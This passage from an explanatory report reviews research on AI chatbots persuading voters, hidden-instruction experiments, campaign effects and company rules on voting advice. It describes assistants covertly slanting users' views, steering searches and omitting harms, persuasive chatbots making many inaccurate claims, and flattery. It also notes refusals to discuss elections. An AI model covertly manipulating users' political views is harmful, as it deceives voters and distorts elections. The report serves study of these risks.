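The published examples show, however, that passages sometimes lost points for expressing opinions. Perplexity's model gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and 0 to one praising Harris's openness. It gave 20 to a defence of Trump's education policy, partly because the passage left out the other side. Other errors were plainly factual. For example, a chatbot wrote that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance that she had dropped by 2024. A referee had asked whether a claim like "Trump handled the pandemic well" can be fact-checked at all. The 22.5-point gap therefore reflects both false statements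 and one-sided praise, although it was nearly as wide in conversations about policy as in those about character.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), who refereed the study, suggest in a commentary published with it, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that persuasive AI may exploit imbalances in models' knowledge. If they are right, even an assistant that doesn't campaign and presents each candidate's case with equal effort could give one side weaker or less reliable arguments.

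### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The elections differed in too many ways to show what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, while the others talked with a chatbot for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The paper reports effects in percentage points, which here mean points on this scale, not shares of the vote.

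Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 9. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. This is firmer evidence of lasting change than the American election experiment provides.

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (points) |
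|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

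Larger models were clearly more persuasive among the open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among the companies' own finished products, the link between size and persuasion was too weak to detect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than Grok-3 or GPT-4.5, though both were probably much larger.

The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, about twice the gain the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in computing power. The two versions were probably the same size and differed in their later training, when a company shapes how a model behaves, though outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. A company could therefore make an assistant considerably more persuasive through an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

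Hackenburg's team also trained models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the team's first experiment had no detectable effect on persuasion. The team then used 56,283 further conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model ranked highest. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards in the leading companies' products won't stop a campaign that builds its own chatbot this way.

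Giving people new information was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques recommended by political psychologists did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

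Chatbots given a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party, were only 0.4 points more persuasive than chatbots without this information. This agrees with the Polish result, but it is weak evidence about conditional matches, because in both studies the conclusion was fixed and the chatbot used personal details only to choose arguments for it.

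The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Hackenburg's estimates for model size would imply only modest gains in persuasiveness from more computing power, but the effects of later training are much harder to predict.

### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. When told to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion, and that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the versions they tested.

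The researchers didn't directly assign the number of claims, and instructions to provide information may change other features of an answer, such as its tone or structure. But the Canadian and Polish chatbots were less persuasive without facts, which makes a causal link between factual claims and persuasion more plausible.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. A web-connected version of GPT-4o, whose ratings closely matched those of human fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all conversations as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking the most persuasive reply also made open models slightly less accurate. Training them to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

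The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, nearly seven of them (30%) inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, about one of them false.

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg's team found no evidence that inaccurate ones made chatbots more persuasive. In the American election experiment, the Trump chatbot was less accurate than the Harris chatbot but no more persuasive.

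The most direct test of whether false claims make a chatbot more persuasive was too weak to settle the question. Hackenburg's team told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so people saw almost the same mix of true and false claims as before.

False claims may persuade about as well as true ones, because people who hear more than 20 claims in nine minutes can't check most of them. If so, a chatbot that runs out of good evidence could keep persuading people with bad evidence, even if no one meant it to deceive.

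These findings also matter for balanced presentation. If people respond to the sheer number of claims, ChatGPT's longer entry for Senator Capito in the NPR exchange may have helped her, even though ChatGPT was honest about the gap in the other entry. Making the entries equally long would not be a good solution if the assistant had to guess to fill the shorter one.

### Paid participants and chatbots with orders

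Participants in these experiments had reasons to keep listening. They were paid members of survey panels, and the American study asked its participants to be open and honest with the chatbot. A referee warned that people willing to spend several minutes talking to an AI may also be easier to persuade. The authors agreed, and added that a campaign would struggle to start such conversations with the other side's supporters, whose views shifted most. The British participants could have stopped after two turns without losing their basic payment, so their average of seven turns suggests some real interest, although they had still come to take a survey.

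Participants' beliefs about the chatbot also matter. The American study's supplement shows that the researchers told participants the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and revealed its instructions only afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) states that participants knew it would try to persuade them. Many may have noticed that it was arguing for one side, but the researchers hadn't warned them.

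This makes the results a better guide to an assistant with a reputation for neutrality than to an openly partisan campaign chatbot. Given how much DiGiuseppe and Robison's bias warnings reduced ChatGPT's influence, a chatbot that introduced itself as working for the Harris campaign would probably have swayed fewer Trump supporters.

All the outcomes were answers to survey questions, mostly given minutes after the conversation. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. The American team explained the experiment to participants before election day to avoid affecting real votes, so the study can't show how anyone voted after being persuaded.

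Campaigns also expose voters to competing messages, whereas each person in the experiments heard from one chatbot, with no reply from the other side. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside a laboratory can ignore a source altogether. A commentary in *Science*, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, concludes that AI is persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so. Another of *Nature*'s referees thought the results might be mildly reassuring, because the chatbots were politer and more accurate than much of what voters hear from cable news, social media and friends.

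One referee objected that the study had not corrected for testing dozens of effects, some of which will look significant by chance. The authors at first refused to make the correction because they had registered their main predictions in advance, but they later added corrected figures. Their method estimates from the data how many of the tested effects are real, and it made some results look stronger than before. For example, the corrected p-value for the difference between policy and personality conversations is lower than the original. The main shifts in candidate preference are clear enough to survive any standard correction, but the smaller differences between types of conversation deserve more caution.

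### Chatbots that lean without orders to persuade

Ordinary assistants are not instructed to campaign, so the experiments most relevant to them involve chatbots with an undisclosed political lean. In 2024 Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges. The models tended to favour the Democratic nominee, although the researchers had not asked them to persuade anyone. The Democrat's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to about two in every 100 voters switching sides.

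That figure compares people before and after a conversation. Luettgau and colleagues' search-engine group showed that opinions can shift just as much without a chatbot, so some of the shift that Potter's team observed may have come from thinking about the candidates for a while rather than from the models' lean.

Fisher and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the chatbots' bias themselves. They randomly gave Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot to use freely while forming opinions on obscure policies and dividing up a city budget. People moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. This is good evidence that a hidden slant can influence decisions. But because the researchers chose how strong the bias was, we can't infer from the results how much an ordinary assistant's slant matters.

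*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the effects of slanted information and flattery separately. Participants used an AI to search for information about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The AI returned material either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. No group received balanced information, so the experiment, like most of the election experiments, measured the difference in attitudes between groups given opposite slants.

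It isn't clear who is most vulnerable. In the ranked-choice experiment, people who believed that machines are generally objective were more susceptible to the slant, but people who trusted AI were less so. In the Canadian election experiment, people who trusted AI were swayed more. Asking users whether they trust an assistant may therefore be a poor way to identify those who need protection.

The evidence on prior knowledge is more consistent. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both slant and flattery. Similarly, chatbots changed Americans' views on Trump and Harris much less than their views on psychedelic drugs. A slant too weak to matter in a presidential race could matter considerably in judicial contests and ballot measures, where Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding.

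## Field results, with chatbots and endorsements on one scale

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to talk politics with a chatbot. Someone who uses an assistant to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet may never raise a political subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change its users' political views during everyday use.

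### Eight weeks with a secretly biased assistant

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them joined a chatbot service built for the study. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations. After four weeks, when participants knew the service well, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

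- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions;
- 1,106 people, the control group, had the same assistant without the instruction;
- 632 people also had the unmodified assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued overtly against their view of UBI.

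The assistant had a hidden instruction to mention UBI only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could make the case for UBI once per conversation, in one or two sentences. Velez and his co-authors chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

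Even so, UBI came up less often than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggested economic topics on everyone's home screen, and by the end the assistant had mentioned UBI to 60% of the group. Overall, it mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Most other political subjects would have given it fewer chances to bring them up. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations, abortion in 0.04% and the midterm elections in about 0.7%.

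| Treatment | Shift on a three-question UBI index (standard deviations) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The researchers call the hidden effect statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which can detect movement only in the intended direction. The ordinary two-sided interval barely includes zero, and seven weekly surveys that included one of the three questions showed no detectable effect. The hidden persuasion may therefore have had no effect. The upper limit of 0.069 is more informative, because it is only a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

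Compared with the control group, people with the biased assistant were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would lose users by secretly persuading them. But participants with the biased assistant did not send noticeably fewer messages during the study, perhaps because they were being paid, so the commercial cost remains uncertain.

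### Why the effect was so small

The researchers' explanation is that people have to receive a persuasive message and then accept it. In the hidden campaign, most users rarely or never saw an argument about UBI, and a passing remark did little to persuade those who did.

Neither the topic nor the sample can explain the tenfold difference, because the overt and hidden arguments concerned the same issue and reached people from the same pool. The models could also persuade people. In a separate trial with 1,000 people, one conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

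Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on those it reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the overt effect.

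The evidence that repetition makes no difference is weak. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give for bringing up UBI. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, yet the first group's views moved no further. But if every such conversation had added the same small amount, each standard deviation of predicted openings would have added only about 0.014 to the effect, which is well within the confidence interval of −0.045 to 0.038.

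Secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain why the hidden effect on UBI was so small. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a randomly assigned assistant, which either secretly argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The secret advocate moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the hidden effect on UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer detectable. The comparison with UBI is loose because the subject differed and the social media instruction was more forceful. It told the assistant to make the full case, leave out harms and steer web searches towards favourable evidence.

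The data can't separate the remaining explanations. The overt conversation was longer, with a median of 212 words about UBI compared with 54 in a hidden one. It also had the user's full attention, and the survey followed immediately, whereas someone might have seen the last hidden argument weeks earlier. The hidden effect was 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey. This could mean the effect fades quickly, but the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 11% of such openings, so most of these people had probably not heard about it that day. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted either.

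For voting advice, the most important difference is who raises the subject. A person who asks whom to vote for is already paying attention and wants an answer. The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions much by adding a discreet instruction to an everyday assistant, but weak evidence about what happens when a voter asks for a recommendation.

### What campaigns achieve

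Political campaigns also have to reach people who are busy with other things, and researchers have measured their effects in many real elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies. In the existing experiments, mail, calls, visits and advertising in the last two months of a general election changed a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). For personal contact alone, including the new studies of door-to-door canvassing, the estimate was 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

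Their explanation is that by then most voters have heard the main arguments and settled on their usual party. Earlier contact can have an effect, but the effect tends to disappear. In Ohio in 2016, canvassers' visits in late August and early September initially raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but by election day there was no sign of the increase.

Persuasion worked better where voters had no party label to follow. On ballot measures the average effect was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). Kalla and Broockman also report clear effects in primaries, although their pooled estimate of 4.5 points has an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. In North Carolina, canvassers left leaflets about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race without discussing it. Support for their candidate rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or very roughly 9 percentage points (about 1 to 17). This is some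 of the best evidence that advice matters more in judicial elections, although it comes from one race.

Advertisements had similarly small effects in a presidential election. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments during the 2016 campaign with 34,000 people and 49 advertisements. Each week, a randomly chosen control group watched a car insurance advertisement instead. The political advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and stated votes by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on votes was not statistically significant. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight corrections, none of which changes either average.

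The effects varied little between advertisements, audiences or stages of the campaign. But *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Tappin, Slezak and colleagues, analysed a larger archive of 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found "small but meaningful variation" in persuasiveness, enough to be useful to campaigns. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised advertisements that drew more than 1.1 million impressions and found little change in the Democratic vote share in official precinct results.

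These results cast doubt on a popular comparison, made in AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, that the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris was about four times as persuasive as a typical political advertisement. The comparison uses the chatbot's effect of 3.9 points out of 100 on likely Trump voters, which leaves out everyone who didn't start on the other side. The 2.9-point gap across all American participants implies an effect of about 1.5 points for each chatbot if they were equally effective. The advertisement's effect of 0.049 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 1.2 points out of 100. The two scales measure answers to different questions, so the conversion is rough, but it puts the American chatbots only slightly ahead of an advertisement. The chatbots in Canada and Poland moved people about 5 points each, but advertisements might have done better there too.

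### The results side by side

The table gives each result in percentage points of support or votes, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Source | Design | Who was reached | Outcome | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, hidden | Field experiment | Users of a study chatbot, 60% of whom saw UBI mentioned | Support for a basic income | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | Measured after eight weeks of use |
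| Velez and colleagues, overt | Survey experiment | The same pool of users, in one conversation | Support for a basic income | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) | Minutes |
| Lin and colleagues, US | Two opposed chatbots | Survey panel members | Stated vote | Harris 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4), Trump 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | After a month, Harris 3.0, Trump none |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Two opposed chatbots | Survey panel members | Stated vote | Carney 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8), Poilievre 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | Minutes |
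| Germann and colleagues | Randomised voting advice website | Paid British participants | Vote for the top-ranked party | 3.7 | 1.6 after the election, not significant |
| Ladd and Lenz | Readers compared with non-readers | Readers of four British papers | Reported Labour vote | 8.6 (3 to 14) | Whole campaign |
| Knight and Chiang | Readers before and after an endorsement | US newspaper readers | Stated support | 1.1, not significant | Rest of the campaign |
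| Kalla and Broockman, candidates | Pooled field experiments | Voters contacted by campaigns | Support for a candidate | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) | Close to election day |
| Kalla and Broockman, ballot measures | Pooled field experiments | Voters contacted by campaigns | Support for a measure | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.0) | Close to election day |
| Coppock and colleagues | 59 survey experiments | Survey panel members | Stated vote | 0.7 (about −0.7 to 2.1) | Minutes |

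The figures from the American and Canadian chatbot experiments measure the gap between two opposing campaigns, so they need to be halved before they are compared with the effect of an advertisement or a canvasser. The UBI figures concern a policy and count neutral people as opposed, so they can be compared with each other but not with votes for a president. The hidden effect is also an average that includes people who never saw UBI mentioned, whereas most of the campaign estimates cover only people the campaign reached.

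The British newspaper figure is the hardest to place on this scale because it comes from readers who chose their papers and includes the effect of weeks of friendly coverage. In a randomized test, *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*, Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem even found suggestive evidence that Trump's support made Americans less likely to vote for a hypothetical Republican in a general election.

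Timing affects nearly every comparison. A chatbot's effect measured minutes after a conversation may look much larger than a canvasser's effect measured on election day just because people haven't had time to forget the conversation or hear counterarguments. The British voting advice trial followed the same people through an election, and its estimated effect fell by more than half.

### How a small effect adds up

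Suppose that 10% of 1,000,000 voters ask an assistant for advice, and 2% of those who ask switch from candidate A to candidate B, whom the assistant favours. That moves 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2,000 votes. A loses 2,000 and B gains 2,000, so the margin shifts by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. In general,

shift in margin = 2 × share who ask × share of those who switch

The 2% is a share of everyone who asks, not a persuasion rate, which would exclude people who already supported B. If half of those who ask already supported B, a 2% persuasion rate would move only 1,000 votes.

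| Share of voters who ask | 0.5% of them switch | 2% switch | 5% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.04 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 1 point |
| 15% | 0.15 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |

The share of voters who ask chatbots how to vote is uncertain. Company records suggest about 1% in the weeks before an election. Before the local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters in Britain had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). The 15% in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* is probably too high as an estimate of this share, because the question was broader.

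At these rates, an assistant's advice would change the outcome of only very close elections. The effect could be larger in contests without party labels. If advice on a judicial race had the same effect as the North Carolina leaflet, about 9 points, and 10% of voters asked for it, the margin would shift by 1.8 points.

A hidden instruction has a smaller effect on each person but could reach many more people. About half of American adults use AI chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). If a company reached all of them and moved 1% of them on a ballot measure, as in the UBI estimate, the margin would shift by one point. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's own view, and a company pushing in one direction would find many users who already agreed, so half a point is more realistic. Even that may be too high,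 because the true effect may be zero and no single company has every user.

### When everyone has the same adviser

Voters have always received bad advice, but mistakes from many different advisers partly cancel. Suppose the 100,000 people who ask for advice consult 100 separate advisers, with 1,000 followers each. Every adviser makes a mistake that moves 20 votes and is equally likely to favour A or B. If all the mistakes favoured B, 2,000 votes would move. Usually some favour A and others favour B, and the typical net movement is 20 × √100 = 200 votes.

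If all 100,000 people use one assistant with one bias, all 2,000 votes move the same way. The same number of people receive bad advice in both cases, but the effect on the election is ten times as large with a single assistant.

Real advisers are neither fully independent nor identical. If any two advisers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical net movement among *n* advisers of equal size is

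typical net movement = 2,000 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

With 100 advisers and a correlation of only 0.25 between their errors, this is about 1,000 votes, half as many as with a single assistant. Adding more advisers barely lowers the number, because the correlated part of their errors never cancels. Newspapers with the same owner and friends with the same politics also share errors, so the errors in human advice don't cancel completely either.

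AI assistants share some errors. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models from three companies invented profiles of Japanese voters, and all five converged on the Communist Party for those with left-leaning views. A left-wing voter who switched assistants would probably have received the same recommendation. An error in a single model can also affect many voters. When Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini the views of 6,022 Germans, it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

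However, a shared error does not necessarily push everyone towards the same side. An assistant that exaggerates what users tell it might steer left-wing voters towards parties too far left for them and right-wing voters towards parties too far right. Moderate parties could then lose votes while the balance between left and right stayed almost the same. A shared error is also easier to find and correct than a hundred separate ones, if somebody looks for it and the company is willing to fix it.

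### The missing trial

The 2% in these calculations is an assumption. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned voters to receive a general assistant's plain recommendation and then measured how they voted, though several experiments come close.

Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested a recommendation that came with almost no argument. They gave 441 people a fake personality test, then showed them photographs of eight fictitious politicians for two seconds each. For some participants, four photographs carried a badge that read "+90% compatibility". People in that group were 0.56 standard deviations more willing to vote for the candidates with the badge, and a second experiment found an effect of 0.49. Participants knew nothing else about the candidates, not even their parties, so the result may apply to an obscure local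 race but much less to a presidential one.

Robert Epstein's research group has tested biased advice on more realistic choices. In *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* (Epstein, Huang and colleagues, 2024), undecided voters took a quiz that used a rigged formula to match them with candidates. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), 1,736 Americans chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia after receiving biased answers from a search engine's answer box or a voice assistant. Both studies measured preferences within an experiment, and the Americans in the second couldn't vote in Australia.

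*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots that leaned towards the Democrats. It used real candidates and had a comparison group of 240 people who wrote down their political thoughts without talking to a model. But the models discussed the candidates and did not recommend one, and the researchers measured preferences, not votes. Ash and colleagues did ask Californians how they had voted after using BallotBot, but it explained ballot measures without advising on them.

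The British test of WhoGetsMyVote comes closest to the missing trial. It asked people about their votes after the election, but its recommendation came from a fixed questionnaire. An assistant's recommendation may have more influence, because the assistant can answer users' questions and objections, or less, because users can talk the assistant into agreeing with them.

Existing results are too mixed to fill the gap. In the UBI experiment, passing remarks had almost no effect, but participants hadn't asked for advice. Outside politics, Choi and colleagues found that savers followed an AI's recommendation, while Maier and colleagues found no detectable effect on donations.

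The trial would also be difficult to run. To reliably detect an effect of 2 percentage points in a close two-candidate race, researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group, although asking people beforehand how they planned to vote would reduce that number considerably. Because ballots are secret, researchers would have to rely on how participants said they voted, or randomise whole precincts and compare official results. Any effect would also be a change in real votes, which Lin's team took care to avoid.

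## The rules companies and governments have set

AI companies and governments have had to write rules on voting advice without a trial of that kind. Some rules cover what an assistant may tell a voter who asks for help, and others cover what campaigns may do with the technology, such as writing thousands of messages to voters. Companies usually announce both kinds of rules together, but a company can ban campaign messages and still let its assistant recommend a candidate to anyone who asks.

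### OpenAI

After the 2024 US election, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had tried to keep ChatGPT from stating political preferences or recommending candidates, even when users asked directly. This rule excludes endorsements and, on a plain reading, also bars ChatGPT from naming the candidate who best fits a user's priorities, since that is still a recommendation. It leaves open whether ChatGPT may rank candidates on a single criterion, as Chris Johnson later requested when he asked it for the most libertarian one.

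OpenAI's wording had changed by the next national election. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "objective by default, with the user in control" and says it should not manipulate users or hide relevant facts and viewpoints to nudge them in one direction. The document contains no rule on recommending candidates.

The 2026 wording comes closest to balanced presentation, but "by default" implies that users can ask for something else. OpenAI doesn't explain whether that includes a conditional match, or even ChatGPT's own choice of candidate. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped its earlier rule. ChatGPT resisted Johnson's request at first, so some instruction or training against recommendations may still have been in place.

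### Anthropic

Anthropic's broadest rules are in Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic's April 2026 election update, one of the constitution's principles is to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. Anthropic rewards answers that do this in training, then repeats the instruction in the system prompt, a text it adds to every Claude.ai conversation before the user's first message.

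Anthropic has also published some of the character traits it uses in training. One, written in Claude's voice, is that it isn't Claude's place to offer an opinion or try to influence people's views on sensitive topics. The company can issue guidelines on particular subjects, which it wants Claude to put ahead of more general ideas about being helpful.

These principles call for balanced presentation and leave little room for endorsement. They don't settle whether Claude may name the candidate who best fits a user's priorities, because that match is based on the user's opinions rather than Claude's.

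The system prompts are more specific. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page from the Indonesian edition of its documentation, contains three English versions of the prompt for its Claude Opus 5 model. The table shows how each version applies to five typical requests.

| Request | 24 July 2026 | 30 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would you vote for? | Claude may decline to share an opinion | The same, and no verdict on contested questions | The same as in October |
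| I'm a Republican. Who should I vote for? | No specific rule | Claude must not point to the candidate associated with that party | Claude must not answer from party alone |
| Here are my priorities. Which candidate fits? | No specific rule | No specific rule | Claude may name a candidate |
| Which party fits my views? | No specific rule | No specific rule | Claude names candidates or positions, never a party |
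| Can you fill in my ballot? | No specific rule | No specific rule | Claude declines, and doesn't list votes race by race |

Anthropic introduced the October rule four days before the midterm elections on 3 November and relaxed it six days after them. It published no reasons alongside the prompts.

The October version also defined equal treatment as answering questions about every candidate with the same willingness, effort and tone. Claude's answers may differ only where the facts do, or where less is known about one candidate. By this standard, a shorter entry for Rachel Fetty Anderson than for Shelley Moore Capito would be acceptable only if the assistant had tried equally hard to find both candidates' positions. If a user asks only where a candidate stands, Claude leaves out critics' and supporters' arguments. If the user asks for a critique, Claude gives it in full and then adds the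 strongest arguments on the other side in a few sentences.

This rule makes Claude treat candidates equally across conversations, but a single answer can still be one-sided. A user who asks only for the case against one candidate will read many more claims against that candidate than for them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, so such an answer could shift the user's view even though Claude would have criticised the opponent just as thoroughly if asked.

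The November version lets Claude match options to a user's views, within limits, if the user has shared them. Claude should organise each contest around those views and priorities, show where each option fits or conflicts with them, and mention which candidates the user's trusted groups and writers have backed. If the user has shared none of this, Claude should first give a short neutral summary and then ask what matters most to them. Under this rule, Mia Taylor's photograph of her ballot should have led to a summary and a question. Once she had said she wanted to keep Spencer Pratt out of the general election, Claude could probably have named Karen Bass, although the prompt doesn't mention tactical voting.

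Several parts of the rule are hard to apply:

- Claude may use a person's views but may not infer a vote from their ideology alone. "I'm a conservative" is an ideology, while "I want lower taxes, fewer regulations and stricter border controls" is a list of views, yet the two may lead to the same candidate.
- Claude may not list votes for a whole ballot, but the prompt doesn't cover a user who asks about twenty contests one at a time and ends up with the same list.
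- The ban on naming parties suits American elections better than many European ones. In the Netherlands every candidate stands on a party's list, so naming a candidate also names a party. A German voter casts one of two votes for a party, and for that vote Claude can't name the option on the ballot.
- The prompt gives no formula for weighing a user's priorities.

The instructions also differ between versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) shows that an older model, still available to users, received a new prompt on the same day in November without the section on voting advice. That prompt contains only general instructions to be cautious about political opinions and to give a fair overview of existing positions. Two people could therefore ask Claude the same question on the same day and get answers written under different rules. These prompts also apply only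 to Anthropic's own website and apps. Businesses that build products on Claude write their own instructions.

### Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Before the 2024 elections, Google restricted the election questions its chatbot would answer and referred users to its search engine. It has since loosened this rule. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June 2026 that Gemini and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, now responded to election questions. Ordinary Google Search still left out AI-written answers about elections.

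Bernard describes this as a quick test, so the result may not hold for every kind of election question. If it does, fewer people read AI answers about candidates by accident than Google Search's popularity would suggest. Oddly, a person can get an answer in one Google product that the company withholds in another. Withholding AI answers means refusing to discuss elections at all, which is much broader than refusing to choose a candidate. For Gemini, Google's election statement covers links to official sources but not political bias, and Bernard reports no rule on recommendations.

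Other large companies had published even less. According to Bernard, Meta's 2026 election statement covers labels on AI-generated advertising and efforts against deceptive influence campaigns, but not safeguards for its assistant, Meta AI. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its election commitments since the previous campaign. Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that its assistant, Grok, readily endorses candidates. Some companies published their main election statements late in 2024, so they may have filled these gaps after June.

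A company without a published rule still has to decide how to train its assistant, and that training shapes the assistant's answers. But users have no standard to hold the company to, so they can't tell whether an endorsement from Grok is a mistake or what xAI intended.

Commercial incentives may also be moving the largest companies away from refusal. Bernard notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic count some refusals to discuss politics against a model when they measure its bias, so a model that declined every question about candidates could score badly even though it favoured neither party.

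### Rules on campaign use

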